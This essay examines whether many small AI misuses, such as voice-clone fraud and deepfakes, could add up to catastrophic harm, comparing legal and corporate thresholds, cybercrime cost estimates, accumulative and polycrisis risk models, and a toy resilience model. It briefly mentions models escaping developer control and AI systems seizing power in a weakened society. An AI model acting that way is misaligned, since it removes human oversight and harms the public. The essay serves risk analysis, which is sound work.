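# Whether many small AI misuses can add up to catastrophic-scale harm

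## What counts as many small misuses, and what counts as a catastrophe?

Artificial intelligence has made several old kinds of wrongdoing easier. A swindler can use voice cloning to call a pensioner in her grandson's voice, and a propagandist can generate a video of a riot that never happened. Almost all such acts do limited damage, to one family or one afternoon's news. But there are a great many of them, and people who study the risks of AI disagree about whether their combined harm could ever be comparable to that of pandemics, wars and financial collapses, or whether it is an ongoing problem that society can live with, closer to shoplifting.

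*Diffuse misuse* is harmful use of AI spread over many separate acts, each far too small to be a catastrophe. The yearly totals make it hard to dismiss. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received nearly 860,000 complaints in 2024, with an average loss of around $19,000, enough to ruin a single household. The worldwide total is larger, because few victims complain to the FBI and most are not American. *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026) estimates that cybercrime, counting both hacking and online fraud, costs about $500 billion a year worldwide, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. By comparison, the natural disasters of 2025 cost $224 billion, according to the reinsurer Munich Re, cited in *The invisible costs of wildfire disasters in 2025* (2026), an article from UNDRR, the United Nations office for disaster risk.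 Hurricane Katrina, the costliest storm in the American record, cost $200 billion, according to *Costliest U.S. Tropical Cyclones*, a list kept by NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency.

So crimes that rarely make the news together cost more than a year of earthquakes, floods and fires. The comparison is unfair in several ways, and the $500 billion includes crime committed without AI. But the total is large enough that we need to ask what counts as a catastrophe.

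### The forms of diffuse misuse

Fraud is the best-documented small misuse. One example from AARP, the American association for older people, is the "family in distress" call, in which a cloned voice begs a relative for money. The FBI's report for 2025 was its first with a section on AI, which listed 22,364 complaints and nearly $893 million in losses, according to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*. The average loss was about $40,000 per complaint.

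Synthetic disinformation is false material that AI generates and people spread to mislead. Much of it consists of deepfakes, which are realistic audio, images or video, made or altered by AI, of things that did not happen. A typical example would be a fake photograph of an explosion at a power station, posted from an invented account. In an influence operation, someone coordinates many such posts and disguises their origin to shift public opinion or behaviour.

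Election manipulation uses the same tools for a narrower purpose. For example, a recorded call in a candidate's cloned voice might give her supporters the wrong polling day. It overlaps with disinformation but deserves its own heading because a small effect can change the result of a close election. OpenAI puts both under "harmful manipulation", which covers influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns to manipulate opinion or undermine democratic processes.

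Fraud is the only small misuse whose harm is measured in dollars. Nobody counts how many people's minds are changed by fake photographs, for example, so a catastrophe threshold set in dollars will include fraud but leave out most of the harm from other misuses.

Harm counts as many small misuses only if the acts are separate, not just the victims. WannaCry, malicious software that spread by itself across the world's computers in 2017, did a little damage in each of many places and cost around $10 billion by high estimates. But it was a single attack, which somebody could have stopped at its source. A million scam calls by thousands of gangs do count, because they have no single source where somebody could stop them all.

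### Four thresholds

A catastrophic threshold is the amount of death, financial loss or institutional damage above which a document calls harm catastrophic. Several thresholds are in use, and they differ in more than how high they are set.

The lowest threshold is in SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, enacted in September 2025. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, their rules for testing models for catastrophic risks and acting on the results. The law's text, archived in AGORA's collection of AI legislation as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a risk as catastrophic if a frontier model could foreseeably contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to property damage and losses above $1 billion, with the harm "arising from a single incident". This last condition is a *single-incident clause*, a rule that counts harm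 as catastrophic only if it arises from one event.

The clause does a good deal of work. An earlier draft had a higher bar for casualties, more than 100 people, but a wider one for events: MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* quotes it as covering harm from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct". A year's work by one fraud ring is plausibly a scheme. It is much harder to call it an incident, and the enacted text has only that word, without a definition. (If an AI agent, on one instruction, defrauds a hundred thousand bank customers, is that one incident or a hundred thousand? Lawyers could argue it either way.)

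The law also limits what the model must have done. It must have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaped the control of its developer or user, or carried out a cyberattack or a crime such as theft "with no meaningful human oversight". The listed crimes include theft by false pretense, so the definition can cover fraud. But if a swindler types the script for a cloned voice, the scam falls outside the definition however much it earns, because the swindler is closely supervising the model.

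OpenAI's 2026 *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company uses to comply with this law and the European rules, sets a similar threshold of more than 50 deaths but leaves out serious injuries. The threshold is only one part of its definition of systemic risk, so other harms could also qualify, and its list of risk categories includes harmful manipulation.

OpenAI sets a much higher bar in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its scheme for the gravest risks. A footnote defines "severe harm" as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The footnote doesn't require the harm to come from a single incident, but one criterion for the risks that OpenAI tracks most closely comes close to doing so. It requires the harm to be "instantaneous or irremediable", meaning that it is felt at once or is inevitable because no feasible remedy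 exists. Fraud that accumulates over a year, and that banks and police can do something about, would be unlikely to meet that criterion.

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts. They counted an outcome as catastrophic if it caused, for example, more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, such as global democratic collapse, within the five years to late 2030. They note that forecasters in an earlier tournament used a stricter threshold of 800 million deaths.

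The most extreme category, existential catastrophe, has no monetary equivalent. Philosophers use the term for the permanent loss of humanity's potential, whether through extinction or through an irreversible collapse or tyranny.

| Whose threshold | People | Money | Other harm | Must one event cause it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, restated by OpenAI | More than 50 dead or seriously injured (OpenAI: dead) | More than $1 billion | None | Yes |
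| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Thousands dead or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars | None | No, but tracked risks must be instantaneous or irremediable |
| Saeri and colleagues, expert survey | More than 1 million dead | More than $100 billion | Civilisation-scale intangible harm | No |
| Philosophers, existential catastrophe | No figure | No figure | Permanent loss of humanity's potential | No |

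The thresholds also differ in how they weigh lives against money. California's pairs $1 billion with 50 casualties, or $20 million per person, while the survey's pairs $100 billion with a million deaths, or $100,000 per death. At California's rate, $100 billion would correspond to 5,000 casualties. Saeri and colleagues concede that their anchors may not be equivalent, and that some experts may have focused on whichever kind of harm was easiest to quantify. This matters a lot for diffuse misuse such as fraud, which takes a great deal of money but kills few people, and so comes much closer to the survey's financial threshold than to its threshold for deaths.

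Whether diffuse misuse can be catastrophic depends on which of at least four thresholds is used. Suppose AI raised the world's annual cybercrime costs by a fifth, or $100 billion, all through small scams. That is a hundred times California's dollar threshold, but it would not be a catastrophe under SB 53 because no single incident caused it. It would fall short of OpenAI's threshold of hundreds of billions of dollars in the first year and reach it in the second or third if losses can be added across years, which the Preparedness Framework does not specify. It would be at the survey's threshold after one year and far above it after five. It would not come close to being an existential catastrophe.

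### Flows, transfers and uplift

Hurricane Katrina's cost is a one-time total, while cybercrime's is a yearly rate, and measuring by the year is only an accounting habit. At $500 billion a year, cybercrime costs about $1.4 billion a day, which exceeds the dollar figure in California's SB 53. Over a decade, it costs far more than any storm on record. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) make the same point about SB 53 in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, which tries to turn developers' thresholds into comparable numbers. They use the $500 billion as a guide to the order of magnitude, not as the quantity the statute describes.

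There is a case for treating steady losses as less serious than a sudden disaster. Five hundred billion dollars is about half of one per cent of the world's annual output, and banks, insurers and shopkeepers can plan for a loss they expect. Societies also absorb and recover from expected damage better than sudden damage. But people can rebuild once a hurricane ends, whereas the fraud comes back next year and may have grown. The fairest comparison is between a year of cybercrime and a year of all natural disasters, and the central estimate of losses from cybercrime is more than twice as large.

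That comparison has a different problem. A fire destroys a house, but when a swindler empties a savings account, the money still exists and somebody else spends it. Economists call this a transfer, and most of it cancels out in a strict account of society's wealth. Lukosiute and colleagues separate direct losses, which are money that passes from victim to criminal, from the costs of response and defence. Their breakdown implies that about $275 billion of the $500 billion is transfer. The remaining $225 billion goes on repairs, consultants, legal fees and security, which take up labour and equipment that people would otherwise have put to better use.

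Halving the figure is not right for every purpose. SB 53 counts "loss of" property, tangible or intangible, and someone whose account is emptied has lost property, as has someone whose house burns down. The strict account also omits victims' distress and the suffering of people whom traffickers force to work in scam centres. Lukosiute and colleagues leave both out, along with reputational damage and lost trust in online services, and think such costs may exceed the ones they measured. Disaster figures can also omit costs. Munich Re estimates that the Los Angeles fires of January 2025 cost $53 billion, but UNDRR also cites independent estimates of the total economic damage between $250 billion and $275 billion. The fires reach OpenAI's threshold of "hundreds of billions" only on the wider count.

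The distinction that people most often neglect is between total harm and the part of it that AI adds. The *baseline* is the harm that would occur without the AI system in question, and *uplift* is the increase over the baseline that AI causes. Anterola and colleagues write the expected yearly harm from one type of attack as a product:

expected harm = number of attempts × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

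They calculate the harm with and without AI, then add up the differences across all types of attack. In an invented example, a gang makes a million calls a year, one in a thousand succeeds, and each success brings in $2,000, for a total of $2 million. Voice cloning then lets the gang make twice as many calls and raises the success rate by half. Because these two moderate improvements multiply, the total triples to $6 million, of which $4 million is uplift from AI.

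A small percentage increase in cybercrime can add a great deal of financial harm because existing losses are so large. Lukosiute and colleagues calculate that, from a baseline of $500 billion, a 20 per cent increase would add $100 billion, 2 per cent would add $10 billion, and 0.2 per cent would add $1 billion. The baseline is uncertain, though. At the bottom of its confidence interval, AI would have to double cybercrime to add $100 billion, while at the top a 10 per cent increase would be enough. The researchers also warn that the data are too poor to detect such increases directly.

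The FBI's figures don't measure uplift. Victims reported $893 million in AI-related losses for 2025, about 4 per cent of all reported losses. Some of them would have lost money to an ordinary impostor anyway, and those losses belong to the baseline. Other victims never learned that the voice or photograph was artificial, so the AI-related figure leaves out their losses. These errors run in opposite directions, and nobody knows how large either one is.

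The documents also use different baselines. For the risks it tracks, OpenAI asks whether the outcome was already possible, at that scale and cost, with the tools of about 2021. California's lawmakers ask only whether the model "materially contributed", which it might have done even if the crime would have happened anyway.

### Three claims

"Small harms add up to a catastrophe" can mean three things, and they need different evidence.

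The most modest claim is that the *additive harm*, which is only the total of the separate harms, is large. Anterola and colleagues use an additive method in this sense, since they sum over types of attack and include no term for how one type affects another. Testing the claim requires good figures for losses and for uplift.

A stronger claim is that the harms worsen one another. *Interaction* is the extra harm that results. If people learn from voice-cloning scams to hang up on their bank, they miss its real warnings and the next fraud is easier. The Los Angeles fires are a plainer example. They destroyed housing, which pushed up rents, and the city lost workers who could no longer afford to live there. UNDRR uses the term "risk spirals" for losses that leave people less able to withstand the next hazard. Evidence for interaction has to show the link between one harm and the next, which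 a large total does not do.

The strongest claim is that the harms push society past a *tipping point*, a level of strain beyond which a system declines by itself instead of recovering. This doesn't follow from the claim that harms interact. Suppose each dollar of harm causes another 20 cents of harm, which causes another 4 cents, and so on. The total approaches $1.25. If each dollar causes another 50 cents, the total approaches $2, which is serious but still limited. The total grows without limit only if each dollar causes at least another dollar. Harms can therefore make one another considerably worse in a society that is nowhere near collapse. Theories of accumulation address how the follow-on harm might grow as institutions weaken.

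What has to be shown depends on the threshold for catastrophe. Small harms can pass $100 billion just by adding up, but global democratic collapse or the permanent loss of humanity's potential would almost certainly take a tipping point. A tipping point can also be reached without a large total. A handful of fakes with a trivial dollar cost might tip over a country that has a disputed election and courts that few people trust. Adding up fraud losses would not show how close that country was to tipping.

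## How could small harms add up to more than their sum?

Two philosophers have described in detail how harms from AI might interact and push a society past a tipping point. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls her account the accumulative hypothesis. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, describes a polycrisis, a set of crises that worsen one another. Both papers concern existential catastrophe, the most demanding of the thresholds in use. They also cover much more than misuse, discussing fraud and fakes alongside unemployment, surveillance and weapons.

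### The accumulative hypothesis

Most writing on existential risk from AI describes a sudden disaster. In the standard thought experiment, a superintelligent machine with the goal of making paperclips turns the planet's resources, people included, into paperclips. Kasirzadeh calls this view of AI risk the decisive hypothesis and quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who defines a catastrophe as "a single decisive event rather than any combination of events that is bad ...".

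Under that definition, small harms cannot add up to an existential catastrophe, whatever they do to humanity. This follows from the wording alone, as with the single-incident clause in California's law. Nobody has to accept that wording, and Bales uses another phrase of Ord's, "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential", which sets no condition on speed. The narrower definition also creates a practical problem, because researchers who adopt it have no reason to look for slow routes to the same outcome.

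Under the accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions gradually weaken society's resilience, its capacity to absorb damage and recover, until even a modest event can trigger an irreversible collapse. Kasirzadeh compares this build-up to greenhouse gas emissions, which are individually minor but together change the climate.

Carbon dioxide accumulates because much of what people emit in one year is still in the air decades later. Harm from fraud accumulates in the same way only if each fraud does damage that lasts until the next, such as distrust or a depleted police budget. If a town recovers from one year's scams before the next year's begin, the harm doesn't build up. Whether small harms add up therefore depends largely on how long the damage lasts compared with how often it occurs, and Kasirzadeh estimates neither.

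She takes her account of the mechanism from systems analysis, the study of how the parts of a connected whole affect one another. The mechanism has four stages, starting with a *perturbation*, a small disturbance such as a software bug or a trading error. The second stage is *propagation*, in which connections carry the disturbance to other places, as when the failure of one power station spreads through a grid. In the third, a *cascade*, the effects grow as they travel, either because one system builds on another's flawed output or because the disturbance goes round a loop and comes back larger. The last is a *transition*, in which one more small push at a critical threshold abruptly changes the whole system, as when a glass shatters under rising pressure.

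A hypothetical case shows how fraud might pass through these stages. Scammers clone the voices of a bank's staff. Customers of that bank, and then of other banks, stop answering calls. The banks can no longer warn people by telephone, so more frauds succeed and even fewer people answer. Then a false rumour spreads that one bank is insolvent. The bank cannot reach its customers to deny it, so they withdraw their money. Each step is plausible on its own, but at each step somebody also has a reason to intervene. The bank can put a notice in its app, the central bank can lend it cash, and in many countries the state insures the deposits. The four stages describe how a disturbance grows when nobody stops it, but they do not show how often somebody would.

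Kasirzadeh's own illustration, which she calls "the perfect storm MISTER", is on a larger scale. The name stands for Manipulation, Insecurity, Surveillance and erosion of Trust, Economic destabilisation, and Rights infringement. In her story, by 2040 deepfakes have made reasonable public debate nearly impossible. Criminals hack refrigerators and mirrors to steal identities, and laboratories with little expertise use AI to design pathogens. Automation has removed nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1 per cent of people control more than 70 per cent of the world's wealth. The world economy has split into an American and a Chinese bloc, governments watch everyone, and people censor themselves.

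Then an AI-driven cyberattack brings down power grids on three continents at once. Financial markets, already unstable, collapse. Riots follow, and years of divisive fakes have made it harder to restore order. Governments are too busy with problems at home to coordinate, regional conflicts grow into wars, and civilisation may not recover.

This is a thought experiment, and Kasirzadeh assigns no probability to it. The deepfakes, the identity theft and the loss of confidence in what people see and hear are the only parts that come from diffuse misuse. Most of the rest comes from employers, governments and traders.

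The trigger also fits the hypothesis poorly, because it is much more than a modest push. An attack that leaves billions of people without electricity would be a catastrophe by itself under California's threshold and almost certainly under OpenAI's. The story therefore shows small harms leaving a society less able to survive a large one, which is a weaker but more believable claim than small harms tipping a society over. Bales mentions the same possibility in a footnote, which says that a society with less capacity to respond is more exposed to pandemics and nuclear war. If that is right, the damage done by fakes could stay almost invisible until a disaster with some other cause.

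A harder problem is that the critical thresholds have no values. In a footnote, Kasirzadeh lists what someone setting them should consider (risk assessments, historical precedents, expert opinion, regular monitoring) but leaves setting them to others. Until someone does, hardly any observation can count against the hypothesis. For example, a society that has absorbed ten years of deepfakes without collapsing may be resilient or may be close to the threshold.

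She answers two objections herself. The first is that a theory with so many interacting parts is too complex to predict anything. She replies that the complexity is realistic, and that it calls for monitoring to detect when disruptions approach a threshold. But monitoring requires knowing what level should trigger an alarm, and she concedes that the early warning signs are an open question. The second objection is that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that today's societies are far more tightly connected, as COVID-19 showed when a local outbreak disrupted the whole world. That is true, but the same connections also helped the world respond. Laboratories everywhere received the virus's genetic sequence, and several had vaccines within a year.

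Kasirzadeh concludes that there is no inherent reason to think the accumulative hypothesis less plausible than the decisive one. That may well be true, but nobody knows either probability, and the comparison would hold even if both were tiny.

### The polycrisis model

Bales breaks the argument into premises, which makes it easier to test. HARMS is the premise that AI will cause several distinct kinds of harm. INTERACTION is the premise that these harms together will be much worse than the sum of what each would do alone. CATASTROPHE is the premise that the result will be bad enough to cause or constitute an existential catastrophe.

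The argument also rests on assumptions about the coming decades. No single government or company dominates the world. Change is fast, but slow enough for people to respond with the help of AI tools. AI agents are common, but none has the boundless appetite of the paperclip maker. AI does become far more capable, and people use it almost everywhere. These assumptions exclude the most familiar routes to disaster, so that if catastrophe is still possible, it doesn't need a machine bent on conquest at the outset. (Bales lets the assumptions fail later on. A world that starts with many centres of power may end with one.)

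HARMS is the easiest premise to accept because it requires only that a good number of the listed harms happen. The list includes cyberattacks, surveillance, disinformation, biological weapons, accidents, unemployment and the concentration of wealth.

To support INTERACTION, Bales gives a couple of examples of how pairs of harms might interact. Cyberattacks might leak the knowledge needed to build weapons, and people alienated by inequality might be easier to deceive. But Bales relies mostly on the more general argument that some harms may weaken society's capacity to respond to any harm. Bales describes four ways this could happen, and diffuse misuse plays a different part in each.

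Damage to what people know best fits the pattern of small harms adding up to more than their sum. Disinformation leads some people to believe false things and others to distrust reliable sources. If the public can't agree on what is happening, it can't agree on what to do about any of the other problems it faces. Small misuses could cause this damage without any larger harm. Evidence on trust is needed to tell whether they have.

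Small harms can add up to more than their sum by exhausting the money, staff and attention needed to respond to them, though this applies only in part to AI misuse. Bales points to Britain during COVID-19, when the pandemic at times left hospitals with little spare capacity, and to "disaster fatigue", in which repeated disasters wear down people's ability to cope. Cybercrime already uses up money on response and defence, but less than a quarter of one per cent of the world's output. Scams may well overwhelm one city's fraud squad, but the world is nowhere near running out of people to deal with them.

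The other two have little to do with misuse. In one, unemployment and inequality undermine the social contract. More people compete for places in the elite, those who fail turn against the elite, and the conflict weakens the state. In the other, the rich protect themselves with private hospitals and gated communities, so they lose the incentive to fix what harms everyone else. Fraud fits this last idea poorly, because people with money are the most profitable targets.

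Harms can also reinforce one another in a loop. In Bales's example, disinformation makes society work less well, which raises unemployment. Unemployment alienates people, and this makes them more susceptible to disinformation. Such loops are most worrying when the effect fades slowly or not at all from one round to the next. As with the dollar of harm that causes another 20 or 50 cents, the total depends on how much harm each round adds, and Bales gives no figure for that.

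CATASTROPHE is the most speculative premise, as Bales acknowledges. There are three main paths to it. A few people, companies or states might gain extreme power and keep it. Competition might push everyone to hand decisions to AI systems, until no human was in control. Or AI systems might seize power, which would be easier if a polycrisis had already weakened society. Disinformation contributes indirectly by hampering the people who would otherwise organise to prevent these outcomes. Fraud contributes so little that most of the model would still hold if every AI scam ended. Bales suggests that efforts to reduce the risk might focus on the concentration of power.

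So the model gives only limited support to the idea that small misuses add up to an existential catastrophe. In the model, small misuses are one contributor among many, and they lead to catastrophe only through larger changes in who holds power.

Bales claims only that each premise is plausible enough to deserve attention. Bales compares this approach to that of NASA engineers, who study how a mission could fail without having to prove that it will. Such a study can reasonably leave out factors that would reduce the risk, and Bales openly sets aside the possibilities that AI will strengthen cyber defence more than attack and that some interactions will reduce harm, as when a dramatic accident leads to stricter regulation.

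The omission does mean that nobody can get a probability from the model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that HARMS has a 90 per cent chance of being true, that INTERACTION has a 50 per cent chance if HARMS is true, and that CATASTROPHE has a 5 per cent chance if both are. The chance that all three are true is then about 2 per cent, which would be alarming for the permanent loss of humanity's potential. But that result depends almost entirely on the 50 and the 5, and defence would lower both.

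### Slow harm without misuse

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe another slow catastrophe, one that could happen without anyone breaking a law. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well at present, partly because they can't run without people. About 60 per cent of American output goes to pay for labour. A state that depends on its citizens' taxes has a reason to listen to them, and it loses that reason if most of its revenue comes from AI profits. Companies and governments that keep humans in charge fall behind those that don't. Institutions gradually drift out of human control, and losing control of one makes it harder to keep control of the others. AI companies, for example, can spend their growing wealth on shaping policy and public opinion.

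Misuse is different in kind from gradual disempowerment. Misuse has a culprit and a victim, the law usually forbids it already, and the harm stops if the culprit does. A firm that replaces its accountants with software has wronged nobody in that sense, and its customers may be better off. Gradual disempowerment also doesn't require institutions to break down. In one version, the economy grows quickly and people stay comfortable while they lose any say over where it is going. Better fraud policing would do almost nothing to slow this, so evidence for gradual disempowerment is not evidence that small misuses add up.

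Other authors use the vocabulary more loosely. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) defines gradual loss of control much as Kasirzadeh defines accumulative risk, with small disruptions that weaken society until a critical event, but classes it as unintentional and uses AI displacing human workers as its example. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists "epistemic erosion" with mass unemployment among the accumulative systemic risks and covers misuse in a separate chapter, under biological, cyber and weapons risks, so a million deliberate fakes could fit in either chapter. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) extends the term further, to the influence that daily conversations with a chatbot may have on its user, and offers its scenario as an illustration rather than as evidence. Because "accumulative risk" can refer to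 crime, automation or conversation, evidence for one of these risks doesn't support the others.

### A toy model of resilience

A small piece of mathematics makes the disagreement more exact. The model below is an illustration, and all its numbers are invented.

Let R be the resilience of an institution, such as a country's courts or its banking system. It runs from 0, when the institution can absorb no harm, to 1, when it is in full health. Let L be the steady load of harm, meaning the resilience that frauds and fakes destroy each year. Repair raises R, which settles at the level where a year's repair equals a year's damage. How far a given load lowers R therefore depends on how repair works.

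Suppose first that help comes from outside the institution and that there is more of it when more is broken:

repair = r(1 − R)

Here r measures the strength of repair. Setting repair equal to L gives R = 1 − L/r. With r = 0.4, each extra 0.01 of load lowers resilience by 0.025, whether the load is light or heavy, so small increases in harm do small damage.

Now suppose that the institution has to repair itself, using whatever strength it has left:

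repair = rR(1 − R)

A court can restore confidence after a scandal by holding a fair trial, but only if people trust it enough to believe the verdict. Repair, rR(1 − R), is greatest when R is one half, where it equals r/4, or 0.1 when r is 0.4. If the load is greater than this maximum, damage exceeds repair at every level of R, and the institution declines until nothing is left.

| Load L | Resilience with outside repair | Resilience with self-repair | Sudden loss that would tip the self-repairing institution |
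|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| 0.05 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| 0.09 | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.32 |
| 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.50 | Any |
| 0.11 | 0.73 | Collapse | None needed |

Under light loads, the two institutions look almost the same. When the load rises from 0.09 to 0.11, the one with outside help falls from 0.78 to 0.73, while the one that repairs itself collapses from 0.66. An increase of about a fifth in the load is enough to push the self-repairing institution past a tipping point.

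The last column corresponds to Kasirzadeh's triggering event. Under a load of 0.09, the self-repairing institution has a second balance point at about 0.34. If its resilience is above that level, it climbs back to 0.66, but if a shock pushes it below, it keeps falling even though the load hasn't changed. Under a load of 0.02, only a shock that destroyed nearly all its resilience would have this effect. The steady load can therefore contribute to a collapse by reducing the size of shock the institution can survive, even if it doesn't directly cause the collapse.

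Collapse can also be slow. If the load rises to 0.11 when R is 0.66, R takes about 32 years to reach zero and spends 18 of those years between 0.6 and 0.4. During those 18 years, an observer would see an institution in mediocre health getting slightly worse. Recovery also becomes harder as R falls. Once R has fallen to 0.2, returning the load to 0.09 is no longer enough, and R recovers only if the load drops below 0.064. With outside repair, R begins to recover as soon as the load falls.

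Interaction between harms does not produce any of this by itself. If repair again comes from outside, but weakness now attracts crime, the load becomes 0.09 plus 0.2 × (1 − R). The loss of resilience doubles, from 0.225 to 0.45, and R settles at 0.55. The harms have made one another much worse, but the institution is stable, so in Bales's terms INTERACTION is true and CATASTROPHE is false.

Most institutions probably have some of both kinds of repair. If a quarter of a healthy institution's repair strength comes from outside, the load of 0.11 that caused collapse before leaves R at 0.61. If half or more comes from outside, the tipping point disappears.

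### Which kind of repair do real institutions have?

Banks are the best example of self-repair, because a bank's safety depends largely on people believing it is safe. Kate Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, uses Kasirzadeh's distinction in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle* and treats financial crises as the model case of accumulative risk. She writes that after decades of deregulation, banks held less and less cash in reserve. This did no visible damage for a long time, because a bank that ran short could borrow from another. Failures stayed small, so they didn't prompt stricter rules, and the system lost its resilience without anyone correcting it.

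Vredenburgh's article is a comment on work by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, who think a serious accident might rally support for a ban on dangerous AI. She finds this convincing for decisive risks, but less so for some accumulative ones, where the system withstands every shock until it is close to the tipping point, so the warning may come too late. After the financial crisis, central banks turned to stress tests, which estimate what a sudden shock would do to a bank. The equivalent in the toy model is measuring the last column of the table instead of waiting for R to fall. Vredenburgh wants similar tests for the social systems that AI may weaken. These will be harder to design, because there is no balance sheet for something like public trust.

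The 2008 crisis also shows the value of outside help, since governments and central banks rescued banks that could not have saved themselves. Most institutions that diffuse misuse might damage could get similar help. A national government can rescue a city's police, and foreign observers can vouch for an election. Existential catastrophe is a harder case, because nobody outside would be left to help if institutions weakened everywhere at once. The theory is therefore most worrying at the largest scale, where it also has the least evidence.

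In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects to this whole style of argument. Jedlička says that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. include only feedback that makes the risk worse and leave out people who notice what is happening and resist it, as the Luddites did in 1811 and Hollywood's writers did when they went on strike. The toy model treats r and L as constants, but Jedlička's objection is that real people change them.

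The criticism is a little too strong. Kasirzadeh draws accumulating harm as a zigzag to allow for local recoveries, and she argues that self-correction weakens as harm builds up, but she does not ask what might strengthen it. Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would coordinate to stop the drift, and reply that companies would use their growing economic power to turn the state and the culture in their favor. Jedlička doesn't discuss Bales, who at least acknowledges the omission.

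Resistance doesn't guarantee a good outcome either. Jedlička expects conflict over AI, possibly violent, and conflict can add to the harm as well as help repair it. The examples are also mostly of people resisting AI itself or the employers who introduce it. The likely response to fraud is more mundane, such as a bank changing its procedures after repeated losses. How quickly such defences improve is an empirical question, and for diffuse misuse it matters more than whether people protest.

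Research on tipping points doesn't settle the question either. *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk* (Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues, 2025) reports that work on harmful tipping points in societies has so far concentrated on the stresses of climate change, and it cites a published critique of how researchers have applied the idea to social life. The paper uses the death of a tenth of humanity, or about 800 million people, as a guide to the size of a global catastrophe. A country whose courts had passed a tipping point would be in serious trouble, but the harm would still be very far below that scale.

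Vredenburgh doubts that the precautionary principle gives clear advice when nobody knows which kind of repair is at work. Roughly, the principle tells a decision-maker to avoid policies with a suitable likelihood of very serious harm. It will usually permit the release of a single new AI system, since one more system adds very little risk and brings real benefits, but it may recommend a halt when applied to all AI systems together. The principle doesn't specify which of these to consider, and politicians focused on the next election will tend to consider one system at a time.

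Cappelen and colleagues reply that an ideal version of the principle would still require a halt to development at some point, because the risk rises each year and eventually exceeds whatever level the principle allows. A careful decision-maker would also consider that this year's development makes next year's more likely. They admit that in practice it is hard to tell when that point has come. In the toy model, for example, at a load of 0.05, halfway to the tipping point, the institution that can collapse and the one that can't differ in resilience by about 0.02, a gap that surveys of public trust are unlikely to detect.

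## How much does AI-assisted fraud cost in total, and does that reach catastrophic thresholds?

To judge whether small harms simply add up to a catastrophic total, researchers need to know how much fraud and hacking cost the world each year and how much of that cost AI has added. They don't need a theory of tipping points. They have a rough estimate of the total cost, but for AI's share they have a few experiments, a new category in the FBI's statistics and a good deal of guesswork.

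### Where the $500 billion comes from

Lukosiute and colleagues at the research organisation GovAI began by collecting 27 estimates of the cost of cybercrime, 20 of which they had to calculate from other people's data. Published figures ranged from tens of billions of dollars a year to tens of trillions. One of the highest comes from eSentire, a security company, which put the cost at $9.5 trillion for 2024 without publishing a method. That would be about 9 per cent of world GDP and more than three times global military spending. The figure is not believable, and companies that sell protection gain publicity from large estimates.

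The RAND Corporation, a research institute, published its methods in 2018, but its three models give totals from $799 billion to $22.5 trillion. The highest total is based on about 900 incidents serious enough to enter a commercial database, and on the assumption that every firm in a sector loses the same share of its revenue. Another model treats all assets, including cornfields, as exposed to attack.

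Complaint data, by contrast, understate losses because most victims never complain. The FBI recorded $16.6 billion of losses in 2024. If only one victim in ten complains, and other countries lose money in proportion to their output, the world total is $16.6 billion × 10 × 3.8, or $631 billion, where 3.8 is the ratio of world output to US output. If nine in ten complain, the total is $70 billion. People with large losses probably complain more often than others, which would make the factor of ten too high, but nobody knows by how much.

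Lukosiute and colleagues therefore prefer victim surveys, in which researchers question a large sample of people or firms, including those who would never have gone to the police. For businesses they use a British government survey of 2,180 firms. In 2025, 43 per cent of firms reported a breach or attack in the past year, 16 per cent of those said it had done actual damage, and the worst incident cost a damaged firm £8,260 on average. That works out at $726 for the average firm, damaged or not. The rest is scaling:

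$726 × 3 × 1.4 million firms × 1.8 × 32 ≈ $176 billion

The factor of 3 accounts for incidents other than the worst one, the factor of 1.8 adds the public sector, and the factor of 32 scales the British figure to the whole world. The researchers round the result to $200 billion, which includes both stolen money and the cost of cleaning up after the incidents.

The factor of 3 is a guess. If the worst incident were a firm's only costly one, the factor would be 1 and the total $59 billion. If all 20 or so attacks that the average victim suffers in a year were as costly as the worst, the total would be $1.2 trillion. The researchers think the true total is nearer the low end, since a few bad incidents usually account for most of the damage. The British officials who run the survey warn against extrapolating from the survey's cost figures at all, and fewer than 80 large businesses supplied any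 cost figures.

For individuals, the source is a 2020 survey by Breen, Herley and Redmiles, who asked about 10,000 American adults about six kinds of online crime. Spread over everyone, including the great majority who lost nothing, the average loss was $49:

$49 × 1.25 ÷ 0.30 × 267 million adults × 3.8 ≈ $207 billion

The 1.25 corrects for inflation, and the 3.8 again scales the US figure up to the world. Dividing by 0.30 allows for crimes that Breen and colleagues didn't ask about, assuming the six they did ask about made up 30 per cent of the total.

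This is weak evidence for a global figure. About $38 of the $49 comes from bank and card fraud, in which roughly 1 per cent of respondents had lost money. So more than three-quarters of the estimate comes from the losses that about a hundred Americans remembered. The 30 per cent share is also out of date. Lukosiute and colleagues put it at 14 per cent for 2024, because investment fraud has grown so quickly, but they still divide by 0.30. Dividing by 0.14 would give $444 billion for individuals and almost $750 billion overall.

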